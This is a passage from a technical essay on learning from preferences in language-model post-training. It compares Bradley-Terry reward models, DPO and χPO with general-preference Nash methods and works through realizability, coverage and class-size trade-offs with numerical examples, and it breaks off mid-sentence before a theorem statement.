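# Learning from General Preferences: What Preference Classes and Policy Classes Must Contain

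## Preferences, rewards, policies and the assumption of realizability

Methods for learning from preferences adjust a language model after its initial training on text. A person, or another model standing in for one, picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training makes the language model likelier to give the kind of answers that people pick. This way, nobody has to write an ideal answer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, though in Lambert's account it still dominates the part that deals with human preferences.

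Many theorems give conditions under which such a procedure will find a good model. They all assume realizability, which means that whatever the procedure is meant to find is among the candidates it searches. Whether this assumption is harmless depends on what the candidates are (reward functions, preference functions or whole language models) and how many there are.

### From comparisons to a reward

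A prompt, x, is the text that a user gives the model, and a response, y, is the complete text that the model returns. A policy, π, is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each response given a prompt, written π(y | x). Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that has already learned from demonstrations. In the simplest arrangement, the reference policy also generates two responses to each prompt in the dataset, and a labeller marks one as better. The resulting pairwise label records the prompt, the winner and the loser. It contains no score, and it is noisy because a second labeller might well choose the other response.

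Getting from labels to scores takes a model of how people choose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual one, the Bradley-Terry model. It posits a hidden reward r*(x, y), a single number for each response, and sets the probability that people prefer y to y′ at

P*(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp(r*(x, y)) / [exp(r*(x, y)) + exp(r*(x, y′))] = σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)),

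where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards split the vote. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response 73 percent of the comparisons, and a difference of 1.39 gives it 80 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. To fit a reward model, one picks from a class of reward functions the one that makes the observed labels most probable.

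With a fitted reward r in hand, the next stage looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses: it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away. The KL weight β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a fitted reward is accurate only near the kind of response that the data contain. It also keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer, as Rafailov and colleagues point out.

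This maximization has an exact solution, π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues propose, solves this equation for the reward, giving r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) is impractical because it requires summing over every possible response, but Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. The preference probability can then be written in terms of the two policies, and one can fit the policy directly to the labels as an ordinary classification problem, with no separate reward model. If the reference policy gives two responses probability 0.5 each and a new policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, then with β = 1 the implied reward difference is log(0.8/0.5) − log(0.2/0.5)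 = 1.39, which corresponds to an 80 percent preference for the first response. With β = 0.1, the same policy implies a difference of 0.139 and a preference of about 53 percent.

### Preferences without a reward

The alternative is to drop the hidden reward and treat the comparison probabilities themselves as the basic object. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, assume only a preference function P*, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a labeller picks the first over the second. It obeys one rule, that the two directions of a comparison sum to one:

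P*(y ≻ y′ | x) + P*(y′ ≻ y | x) = 1.

A response compared with itself therefore scores 1/2. Preferences need not be transitive, so people can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Bradley-Terry does require transitivity, which its critics find too restrictive.

Averaging P* over the responses of two policies, and over prompts, gives the win rate of one policy against the other, P*(π ≻ π′). But without scores there is no highest-scoring response to aim at, so the goal needs restating. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, aim for the policy that does best against its own worst opponent:

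π_Nash = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P*(π ≻ π′)].

This is the Nash policy, also called the minimax winner or the von Neumann winner. Because the game is symmetric, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy wins at least half the time, on average, against every opponent.

Consider one prompt with three responses. A beats B in 80 percent of comparisons, B beats C in 80 percent, and C beats A in 80 percent. A policy that always gives the same response is easy to beat: "always A" loses to "always C" four times in five. Now let a policy choose uniformly among the three. Against an opponent that always answers A, its win rate is

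⅓ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.5,

where the terms come from the times it answers A, B and C. The cycle looks the same from every corner, so the win rate is also 0.5 against "always B" and "always C". Every other opponent is a mixture of those, and so no policy beats the uniform one.

The uniform policy is also the only unbeaten policy. If a policy answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, its win rates against the fixed opponents A, B and C are 0.5 + 0.3(c − b), 0.5 + 0.3(a − c) and 0.5 + 0.3(b − a). These average to 0.5, so at least one is below 0.5 unless all three equal 0.5, which requires a = b = c. Munos and colleagues work through a milder cycle of the same shape, in which three equally common kinds of people produce win probabilities of two thirds.

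The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this ideal. It is the best win rate that any opponent can get against the policy, minus the policy's own win rate against its worst opponent:

DG(π) = max over π′ of P*(π′ ≻ π) − min over π′ of P*(π ≻ π′).

The gap for "always A" is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A policy that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 does worst against "always C", where it wins 44 percent of the time, so its gap is 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12. The uniform policy has gap zero. Some papers replace P* with 2P* − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1, so their gaps are twice as large.

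Most methods for language models put the KL penalty into the game as well. In the version that Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, use, the first player maximizes and the second minimizes

J(π, π′) = P*(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The opposite signs mean that each player is penalized for its own distance from the reference policy. Ye and colleagues prove that this penalty makes the Nash policy unique; without it, several policies can tie. However, the Nash policy is unbeaten only when the penalties are counted. With a large β, it is nearly the same as the reference policy, which another policy may beat comfortably in plain win rate. The duality gap for the penalized game has the same form as above, with J in place of P*.

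### Why theorems assume that the truth is in the class

In the three-response example, suppose a learner knows that each pair has a favourite that wins 80 percent of the time, but not which response it is. Each of the three pairs has two possible favourites, so the preference class contains eight candidate preference functions, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. If the true preference function is the cycle above, the class contains it and the problem is realizable. If A instead beats B only 70 percent of the time, all eight candidates are wrong however much data the learner collects.

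Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, define realizability for prediction problems in general as the assumption that the class the learner fits contains the true function, or true conditional distribution, that generates the labels. Statisticians call such a class "well-specified". The class has to be restricted in some way, because otherwise what the learner observes for one input carries no information about other inputs, and the number of examples needed grows with the number of possible inputs. A language model would then need labels for practically every pair of responses to every prompt.

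Assuming that the class contains the truth lets us conclude that a candidate that predicts well is also close to the truth. Given enough data, fitting finds a candidate that predicts nearly as well as the best one in the class. If the truth is in the class, it is the best candidate, and Foster and Rakhlin show that for squared loss a function's excess error then equals its average squared distance from the truth. Much of the statistical theory still holds without realizability, and they cite an algorithm that reaches the same rate for squared loss. But the guarantee is then closeness to the best candidate in the class, which is not the truth.

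The size of the class matters because every extra candidate is another chance to be fooled. The shortest proof is in MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension*, a set of course notes, and it covers labels without noise. Take a bad candidate, one that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it nevertheless agrees with all of N independent examples is at most (1 − ε)^N, which is below e^(−εN). With |H| candidates in the class, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H| e^(−εN). To hold that chance to δ, it is enough to have

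N = log(|H|/δ)/ε

examples. Bad candidates die off exponentially fast, and this is why the class size enters only through its logarithm. For an error of one percent, doubling the number of candidates costs about 69 more examples, however many there were to begin with.

Preference labels are noisy, so the proof has to change, but the error bound still depends on the logarithm of the class size. For a realizable problem with T examples, Foster and Rakhlin bound the error of maximum likelihood, in a squared distance between probability distributions, by a constant times log|F|/T, where |F| is the number of candidates. If we enlarge the class of eight by letting each of the three win probabilities take any value from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, we get 729 candidates, and a true value of 0.7 is no longer a problem. Using values from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 gives 970,299. The logarithms of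 the three class sizes are 2.1, 6.6 and 13.8, so the last class is about 120,000 times larger than the first, but its error bound is less than seven times larger. Enlarging the class is therefore often worthwhile, although a true value of 0.705 would still fall outside it.

Choosing the size of the class always involves a trade-off. Statisticians split the total error into approximation error, which comes from the best candidate's distance from the truth, and estimation error, which comes from failing to pick the best candidate. Enlarging the class can reduce approximation error, but it raises the bound on estimation error. For a neural network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the logarithm of the number of possible settings is about 89 billion. Theorists replace this raw count with subtler measures, such as the number of candidates needed to approximate all the others. Even so,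 the bounds are probably best read as showing which quantities matter and how they trade off, not as forecasts of any real model's error.

What each class must contain depends on the method. Under Bradley-Terry, most of the requirements follow from assuming that the reward class contains the true reward. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) makes this assumption, then derives a preference class from the reward class through the Bradley-Terry formula and a policy class through the KL-penalized objective. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) state that, for their variant of DPO, assuming that the policy class contains the optimal policy is equivalent to assuming that the reward class contains the true reward.

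This link does not hold for general preferences. Ye and colleagues assume that a finite preference class contains P*, and let the policy class hold every policy that can produce the same responses as the reference policy, so their only realizability assumption is about the preference class. Methods that never fit a preference function instead need the policy class to contain the Nash policy. Those that work in rounds also need it to contain the exact policy that each update prescribes, an assumption called mirror-descent realizability.

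### In the class, in the data, within reach of the computation

Realizability means that the candidates include a right answer. It does not ensure that the data reveal which candidate that is, or that any feasible computation can find it. A guarantee for a real procedure must establish all three.

Huang and colleagues give an example with the smallest class that could pose a problem, one with two reward functions. There is one prompt with four responses. Both functions give a safe response a reward of 1/2. One gives response 1 a reward of 1 and response 2 a reward of 0, and the other swaps the two. The reference policy produces the safe response half the time, but responses 1 and 2 each with probability only 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled pairs. The class contains the true reward function, but roughly one dataset in seven will contain neither response 1 nor response 2, and then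 both functions fit the labels equally well. A learner that picks the wrong one will favour a response whose true reward is 0 over the safe one.

The coverage coefficient puts a number on this danger. For a policy π and data from the reference policy, it is the average ratio of their probabilities over the responses that π gives:

C(π) = E[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π.

Suppose that the reference policy gives response 1 with probability 0.9 and response 2 with probability 0.1. The reference policy has coefficient 1, the lowest possible. A policy that always gives response 1 has coefficient 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and one that always gives response 2 has coefficient 1/0.1 = 10. Mixing them evenly gives 0.5 × (0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × (0.5/0.1), or about 2.8. If the reference policy gave response 2 only once in a thousand draws, the coefficient of "always response 2" would be 1,000, and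 there would be about a four in five chance that a hundred labelled pairs didn't contain response 2. In the example with four responses, the safe response has coefficient 2 and response 1 has coefficient 2n. Response 1 becomes rarer in proportion as n grows, so collecting more data never helps.

Coverage and class size meet in the error bounds. For their variant of DPO, with a well-chosen penalty weight, Huang and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall against a comparison policy π is at most of the order of

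√(C(π) log(|Π|/δ)/n),

times a factor that depends on the range of the rewards. Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class and δ the allowed chance of failure. Going from a coefficient of 1.1 to one of 10 therefore takes about nine times as many labels for the same accuracy.

The dependence on coverage extends beyond one algorithm. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound showing that the base policy's coverage limits any method that chooses among a model's responses with an imperfect reward model. Coverage also matters when the learner fits a preference function instead of a reward. Ye and colleagues warn that a policy optimized hard against a fitted preference function will exploit its errors wherever data are scarce. Letting the learner gather its own data helps, but Foster and Rakhlin show that realizability is still not enough for learning from few interactions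 in general reinforcement learning.

Computation is another obstacle. Finding the Nash policy of the three-response cycle took a few lines of arithmetic, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces there are 10^500 possible responses of length 100, and nobody can write down that game, let alone solve it. Ye and colleagues assume a Nash oracle, a subroutine that returns the exact Nash policy of any preference function it is given, so their theorems concern only the number of labels. Huang and colleagues object that the resulting offline algorithm is computationally inefficient, because it has to optimize over an explicit set of all the preference functions consistent with the data.

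Poor coverage can hurt here too, even when labels are not a problem. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) counts reward queries and samples from the model separately, and proves that the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy is a lower bound on the number of samples, and hence on running time. In the proof's construction, the base model almost never produces the best response. An algorithm can either search the parameter space by brute force, in time exponential in its dimension, or keep drawing responses from the base model until it finds the best one, which takes about as many draws as the coverage coefficient.

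## The case for a scalar reward

People who want to keep the Bradley-Terry reward can defend it reasonably well on realizability, data and computation. Their assumption can be stated in one line, and it supports a strong guarantee for a method that is barely harder to run than DPO and produces a reward model that takes little compute to use. Some of them also argue that a reward can identify the best response even when Bradley-Terry gets the probabilities wrong, because this only requires ranking the responses correctly.

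### One reward, one policy

The assumption is that the reward class contains the true reward r*. It can be restated for a method that searches among policies, because each reward r has exactly one optimal policy, π_r, when the reference policy and the KL weight β are fixed. The rewriting behind DPO recovers r from π_r as β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. So two rewards share an optimal policy exactly when they differ by such a shift, and such rewards give the same Bradley-Terry preference probabilities.

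Replacing every reward in the class with its optimal policy gives a policy class that contains the optimal policy for r* if and only if the reward class contains r*, up to a shift. Searching among policies instead of rewards therefore requires no extra assumption.

This works for one regularizer at a time. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and people prefer the first 80 percent of the time, which is a reward difference of log 4. The optimal policy favours the first response by 4 to 1 when β = 1, by 16 to 1 when β = 0.5, and by about a million to one when β = 0.1. A policy class can easily contain the policy for β = 1 but not the one for β = 0.1. Someone who starts from a fixed network therefore has to assume, for each new β, that the network can represent the optimal policy, whereas starting from a reward class gives the right policy class for every β.

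Either way, only one particular policy has to be in the class, which is less than some related theorems require. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy for every reward function within a given range. Taken literally, this assumption restricts only the reward's range, so labels for one prompt would carry no information about any other prompt. Mirror-descent realizability also requires the class to contain more than one policy.

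### A guarantee from logged comparisons

Missing data is the next problem, because a KL-optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and so exponentiates any error in the reward. In the earlier example with one safe response and two rare ones, suppose that n = 1,000 and neither rare response appears in the data. Suppose the learner therefore picks the wrong reward function and gives the worthless response 2 a reward of 1. With β = 0.05, the multiplier for response 2 is e^20, or about 485 million, and the resulting policy gives response 2 about 96 percent of the time.

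Huang and colleagues fix this with χ²-preference optimization (χPO), which changes one line of DPO. DPO treats β log z as the implicit reward of a response, where z is the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). χPO uses β(z + log z) instead. The only other change is that χPO clips large differences between the two responses' implicit rewards.

The new formula, which they call the link function, comes from a new penalty. Alongside the KL divergence they charge for the χ² divergence, which is half the average squared distance of z from 1 over the reference policy's responses. Expanding the square gives

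D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = (C(π) − 1)/2,

so this penalty is the coverage coefficient up to constants, and a policy pays directly for being poorly covered. At the optimum, the reward equals β times the derivative of the penalty, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The derivative of ½(z − 1)² + z log z is z + log z, and the shift cancels just as log Z(x) did in DPO. The KL part has to stay because the χ² penalty alone can push a probability all the way to zero, and then nobody can recover the reward from the policy. Its weight hardly matters, and Huang and colleagues get the same guarantee with any positive weight up to one.

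With the mixed penalty, the same reward gives a less extreme policy. For the 80 percent preference above, with β = 1, the optimal split is about 67 to 33 instead of 80 to 20. The difference is much larger for high rewards, because z grows roughly in proportion to r/β rather than exponentially. In the example with the wrong reward, still with β = 0.05, the mixed penalty keeps the probability of response 2 at about half a percent and that of the safe response above 99 percent.

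A larger β helps DPO here too, and at β = 0.1 DPO gives response 2 only 13 percent of the time. But Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate example where no β works, because any value large enough to prevent the mistake also keeps the policy too close to the reference.

Their theorem assumes that the labels follow Bradley-Terry, with true rewards between 0 and R_max, and that the reference policy generated the pairs. It also assumes policy realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the optimal policy for r* under the mixed penalty. Finally, it assumes bounded implicit rewards, meaning that for every policy in the class, the values of β(z + log z) for any two responses to a prompt differ by at most V_max. This last assumption is milder than it looks, because the optimal policy satisfies it with V_max = 2R_max, so in principle one can remove every policy that breaks this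 limit without losing the optimal one.

With a suitable β, the bound already given for the learned policy π̂ against a comparison policy π reads in full

J(π) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max e^(2R_max) √(C(π) log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where J is the true expected reward and ≲ hides a constant. The important part is that C(π) is the coverage of the comparison policy alone. Guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. If a good policy has coefficient 10 and some foolish policy in the class has coefficient 1,000, a bound of the DPO kind needs about a hundred times as many labels. Huang and colleagues also prove that under general preferences no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends on the Nash policy's coverage alone, which is probably the best single argument for keeping the reward.

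The earlier bound needs a suitable β, but the best β depends on C(π), which the learner doesn't know. A β chosen without knowing C(π) gives a bound with C(π) in place of its square root. When the policy class comes from a reward class, a single β achieves the better bound against all comparison policies, but Huang and colleagues do not know how to find it from data.

### Why the proof works

The proof starts by treating the learned policy as a reward model with implicit reward r̂ = β(z + log z). Training then amounts to a maximum likelihood fit over a class that contains r*, up to a shift. By a standard bound, r̂ predicts reward differences well on pairs like those in the data. If ε is the root-mean-square error on such pairs, then ε² is of the order of log(|Π|/δ)/n, times a factor for the range of the rewards.

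r̂ must also be accurate for other policies. A policy's average error over its own responses equals the average, over the reference policy's responses, of z times the error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most √C(π) ε, up to constants. Applying the inequality to both the comparison policy and the learned policy gives a bound that includes √C(π̂) ε. Nothing so far prevents C(π̂) from being very large, and for DPO the argument goes no further.

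For χPO there is one more fact to use. The learned policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward under the mixed penalty, so its penalized score is at least as high as that of the comparison policy. This lets us subtract the penalty from the troublesome term, leaving roughly

√C(π̂) ε − β C(π̂)/2.

However large C(π̂) is, this expression never exceeds ε²/(2β). A KL penalty could not do the same, since the KL divergence is at most log C(π̂), which grows far more slowly than √C(π̂). The comparison policy pays its own penalty of about β C(π), and the total is of the order of

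√C(π) ε + β C(π) + ε²/β.

A large β makes the learner too conservative to match the comparison policy, while a small β lets it exploit errors in r̂. Setting β = ε/√C(π) balances these two effects. For example, with ε = 0.01 and C(π) = 4, β is 0.005 and all three terms equal 0.02.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a summarization dataset, with a one-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. At a standard setting for DPO (β = 0.05 and one pass through the data), χPO won 56.5 percent of comparisons and DPO won 55.8 percent, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0 percent and DPO won 38.0 percent. With β = 0.005, χPO stayed above 50 percent throughout, while DPO fell from 14.7 percent after one pass to 0.5 percent after four. In this experiment, the new link function helped mostly at poor settings. Huang and colleagues tested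 only one small model on one task, and they call the evaluation preliminary.

### The price of a wide reward range

Because of the factor e^(2R_max) in the bound, raising R_max from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of labels needed for a given accuracy by e^4, or about 55, even if V_max stays the same. Huang and colleagues call this exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, the worse response wins about one comparison in 150 when the reward difference is 5 and about one in 400 when it is 6, so telling these differences apart takes many labels.

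Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) find the same effect in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true reward differences as data accumulate, provided that the true reward is a smooth function of the network's inputs and that pairs in which one response almost always wins are rare. Converting an error in probability into an error in reward means dividing it by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This multiplies the error by 4 when p is 50 percent, but by about 150 when p is 99.3 percent. Sun, Shen and Ton recommend comparing responses of similar quality.

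According to Viano and colleagues, every known method that learns only from rankings needs a number of labels that grows exponentially with R_max, and other researchers conjecture that offline methods can't avoid this. Letting the learner generate new responses during training can move the exponential into less important terms. Viano and colleagues instead ask for a rating gap, an estimate of how much better the winner is. If the gaps are right on average and have Gaussian noise, the error bound for one of their methods grows only polynomially with R_max. Both remedies keep the scalar reward, and the second requires it to represent more.

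### Scoring and sorting

A trained reward model is simple to use. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the final hidden state into one number, as Lambert describes. Developers can use that number as the reward in training. They can also use it to rank several responses to a prompt and show the user only the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-N sampling.

A scalar reward model needs K evaluations to score K responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that a preference model that reads two responses at a time needs a number of evaluations proportional to K². For 500 responses, that means 124,750 pairs instead of 500 evaluations. Checking each pair in both orders doubles the number of pairwise evaluations, but it is sensible because such models can give different answers when the responses swap places. Even after all these comparisons, there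 may be no response that beats all the others.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a preference model that turns each response into a vector once and then compares the vectors. It can represent cycles and still needs only K evaluations of the large network for K responses, which weakens the argument that a scalar reward saves computation. A scalar reward still has the advantage that its scores always produce a ranking with a top, which cyclic preferences do not.

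Lambert writes in the November 2026 edition that most preference tuning uses Bradley-Terry models, which give each response a scalar reward. Language models prompted to act as judges, the obvious alternative, tend to score lower than existing reward models on the benchmarks for this task. So far, this is some evidence that scalar rewards work well enough in practice, but those benchmarks don't test whether a single score can capture everything in people's preferences.

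### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that critics of Bradley-Terry hold reward models to the wrong standard. If the aim is to find the best response, it is enough to learn the true reward up to a monotonic transformation, which can change the gaps between rewards but not their order. They call this property order consistency. Suppose the true rewards of three responses are 0, 1 and 3, and a model learns 0, 10 and 11. The model underestimates the probability that the third response beats the second, giving 73 percent instead of 88, but best-of-N sampling still picks the third.

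They assume only that a true reward exists and that the chance of a labeller picking the better response rises with the reward difference, from one half towards one. The Bradley-Terry logistic curve satisfies this, as do many others. As long as the labeller is right more often than not on every pair, the best prediction for each pair is the response with the higher reward, so a model that predicts the labels as well as possible gets the true order despite the noise.

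Turning this into a guarantee for an imperfect model is harder. Sun and colleagues prove one, but only under demanding conditions. For instance, if the model agrees with 99.95 percent of labels, and labellers are right at least 99.5 percent of the time on all but a small fraction κ of pairs, then the model orders at least a fraction 0.91 − κ of pairs correctly. In their experiments, they treat label error rates of 5 to 38 percent as realistic. Even at 5 percent, no model can agree with more than 95 percent of fresh labels, so the proposition doesn't apply. The informal argument seems sound, but the proposition offers little support for it on data of ordinary quality.

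Order consistency also has limits unrelated to noise. It assumes a true reward exists, which rules out cyclic preferences. And the order is enough only for procedures that pick the top response. A KL-regularized policy also depends on the size of the reward differences. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, the rewards 0, 1 and 3 put 84 percent of the probability on the third response, while the rewards 0, 10 and 11 put 73 percent on it, even though the order is the same.

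Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry models with ordinary classifiers that predict from a single response whether it won its comparison. Across more than 12,000 runs, with six base models and two datasets, they used the learned scores to choose among 500 responses per prompt. The classifiers did better overall, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong. Another reward model supplied both the labels and the final grades, so the preferences in these experiments were based on a scalar reward by construction. The results therefore support replacing the Bradley-Terry loss but cannot show whether human preferences fit a scalar reward.

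### One label per pair

If people disagree, there may be no true reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) recounts that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count when every pair gets the same number of comparisons and the reward function is unrestricted. A response's Borda count is the sum of its vote shares against each of the others. This ranking can overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats each other colour by three votes to two, but the fitted reward puts red first because red gets seven votes in total and blue gets six.

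In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that reward-based training works so well despite such failures because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. If exactly one person compares each pair of responses, every share of the vote is 0 or 1, and a response's Borda count is the number of opponents it beats. A response that beats all the others (a Condorcet winner) has the highest possible count, so it gets the highest reward. If the labels form a complete ranking, the fitted reward recovers that ranking.

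The condition excludes pairs with several labels and pairs with none. It covers a labeller ranking four to nine responses to a prompt, but not the many responses that nobody has compared. More importantly, the "majority" on each pair is now a single person. Suppose we label the colour example by drawing one of the five people at random for each pair. Blue comes first in 36 percent of the resulting datasets, red comes first in 40 percent, and the labels form a cycle in the other 24 percent. The theorem holds in every one of these datasets, but the group's favourite usually doesn't come first, so consistency with the collected labels is a much weaker property than consistency with the group's preferences.

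Another problem is that if the three labels form a cycle, the fit gives all three responses the same reward, even though each pair's only label favours one response over the other. Xiao and colleagues accept this and call the consistency of current practice "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on labels.

For developers who can collect several labels per pair, they propose taking a majority vote on each pair and fitting the reward to the results. In the colour example, this puts blue first. When every labeller gives a complete ranking, the method always ranks a Condorcet winner first and never ranks a response below one that everybody considers worse. However, because a majority of 51 percent counts as much as one of 99 percent, the fitted reward no longer estimates win probabilities. The χPO guarantee also no longer applies, since it needs labels that follow Bradley-Terry.

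## The case for learning the preference function itself

Every defence of the scalar reward depends on the assumption that one number per response is enough to describe what people prefer. Critics point to preference patterns that this assumption excludes, including some without cycles. They propose fitting the preference function P* directly, which requires only that the preference class contain P*. This second assumption is weaker, but the guarantees based on it require computations that nobody can carry out exactly.

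### What Bradley-Terry rules out

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that y beats y′, log[P*(y ≻ y′)/(1 − P*(y ≻ y′))], equal the reward difference r(y) − r(y′). For any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. Any two of the probabilities therefore determine the third. If people prefer A to B 90 percent of the time and B to C 90 percent of the time, then they must prefer A to C with log-odds 2 log 9 = log 81, or about 98.8 percent of the time.

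Suppose A beats C only 90 percent of the time. These preferences have a clear order, yet no reward function reproduces them. With equally many labels for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 84 percent for A over B, 84 percent for B over C and 96 percent for A over C. The fit gets the order right but all three probabilities wrong. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, the fit got even the order wrong, although the majorities there contain no cycle.

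More labels don't fix these errors, which depend on which pairs the labellers saw. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted reward matches each response's average win rate against the sampling policy, and that whenever the fit is imperfect, some other sampling policy leads to a different reward. If B makes up a tenth of the sampled responses and A and C share the rest equally, the three predictions above become 78, 78 and 93 percent. The best preference function doesn't depend on the sampling policy, because its prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first response, however the pair was chosen. So when developers alternate between training and collecting labels, they can keep extending an old preference model, whereas they have to refit a reward model. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that this independence is exact only with unlimited data and a class that can represent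 the preference for every pair.

Cycles break the rule more badly, and a population can have one even if every person in it is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the log-odds around the triple add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.1, instead of zero. With equally many labels per pair, the fitted reward is again a three-way tie. The cycle remains with unequal groups as long as each is smaller than half the population. Bradley-Terry rules out cycles by assumption, though how often real labellers produce them is an empirical question.

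### When the reward fits and the goals still differ

Munos and colleagues also argue that maximizing reward can be the wrong goal when Bradley-Terry fits perfectly. Let A, B and C have rewards 0, log 9 and log 2. Then B beats A 90 percent of the time and C 82 percent of the time, and C beats A 67 percent of the time. If every policy is allowed, "always B" is best by either standard. Now allow only policies that answer A exactly twice as often as B. The highest average reward goes to the policy that answers A two thirds of the time and B one third, with (log 9)/3 = 0.73 against log 2 = 0.69 for "always C". But "always C" beats that policy, with a win rate of

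⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × 2/11 = 50/99.

B's high reward counts in full towards the average, while B can never win more than all of its comparisons.

A margin of half a percentage point under an unusual constraint is a weak objection. But Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty can have nearly the same effect as the constraint, and with a penalty the two goals lead to different policies even in ordinary cases. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with an 80 percent preference for the first, the reward-maximizing policy splits 80 to 20 when β = 1. In the penalized game, the Nash policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(w(y)/β), where w(y) is the response's win rate against the Nash policy itself. The two win rates differ by 0.3, so the split is only 57 to 43. When β = 0.1, the Nash policy splits 95 to 5, while the reward-maximizing policy splits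 about a million to one.

This disagreement comes from what each method averages. Ye and colleagues point out that if the players' payoff were the log-odds instead of the win probability, the game under Bradley-Terry would separate into two ordinary reward-maximization problems. They use the probability mostly for historical reasons. Someone who wants to maximize win rates could fit a Bradley-Terry reward, convert it to probabilities and solve the resulting game. So I would not count this argument in favour of a larger class, which is justified instead by the preference patterns that Bradley-Terry excludes.

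### A class that contains the preference function

Ye and colleagues assume that P* belongs to a class 𝒫 of preference functions, which they make finite only to simplify the proofs. If 𝒫 contains every Bradley-Terry function that a given reward class produces, as well as some others, this assumption is strictly weaker than realizability for the reward class.

An unrestricted class of preference functions is much larger than a class of reward functions. Ten responses to a prompt have nine independent reward differences but 45 pairwise probabilities. If each of these numbers can take 99 values, the logarithm of the class size is about 41 for rewards and 207 for unrestricted preferences, so the usual kind of error bound requires five times as many labels for preferences. For 500 responses, the factor is 250. A usable preference class has to link the pairs so that labels for some of them carry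 information about the rest.

Their algorithm for a fixed dataset of n labelled pairs has three steps:

1. Find the function P̂ in 𝒫 that makes the labels most probable.
2. Keep every P in 𝒫 that nearly agrees with P̂ on the logged pairs, meaning that the squared differences between their predictions add up to at most log(|𝒫|/δ).
3. Score each policy by its result against the worst opponent under the worst function still in the set, and return the policy with the highest score.

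In symbols, the last step is

π̂ = arg max over π of [min over π′ and over the remaining P of J_P(π, π′)],

where J_P is the penalized game with P in place of P*.

The class of eight from the first section, in which every pair has a favourite that wins 80 percent of the time, shows why the third step is worthwhile. Suppose the dataset contains many comparisons of A with B and of B with C, but none of A with C. The labels show that A beats B and B beats C, which leaves two candidates, a ranking and a cycle. A learner who assumes the ranking will always answer A, and if the cycle is true, that policy wins only 20 percent of the time against C. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the cautious policy answers A two thirds of the time and B one third, and wins at least 40 percent of the time against every opponent, whichever candidate is true. Because the comparison of A with C is missing, this guarantee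 is still ten percentage points below the Nash policy's, and more labels on the other two pairs would not close the gap.

In general, Ye and colleagues prove that with high probability

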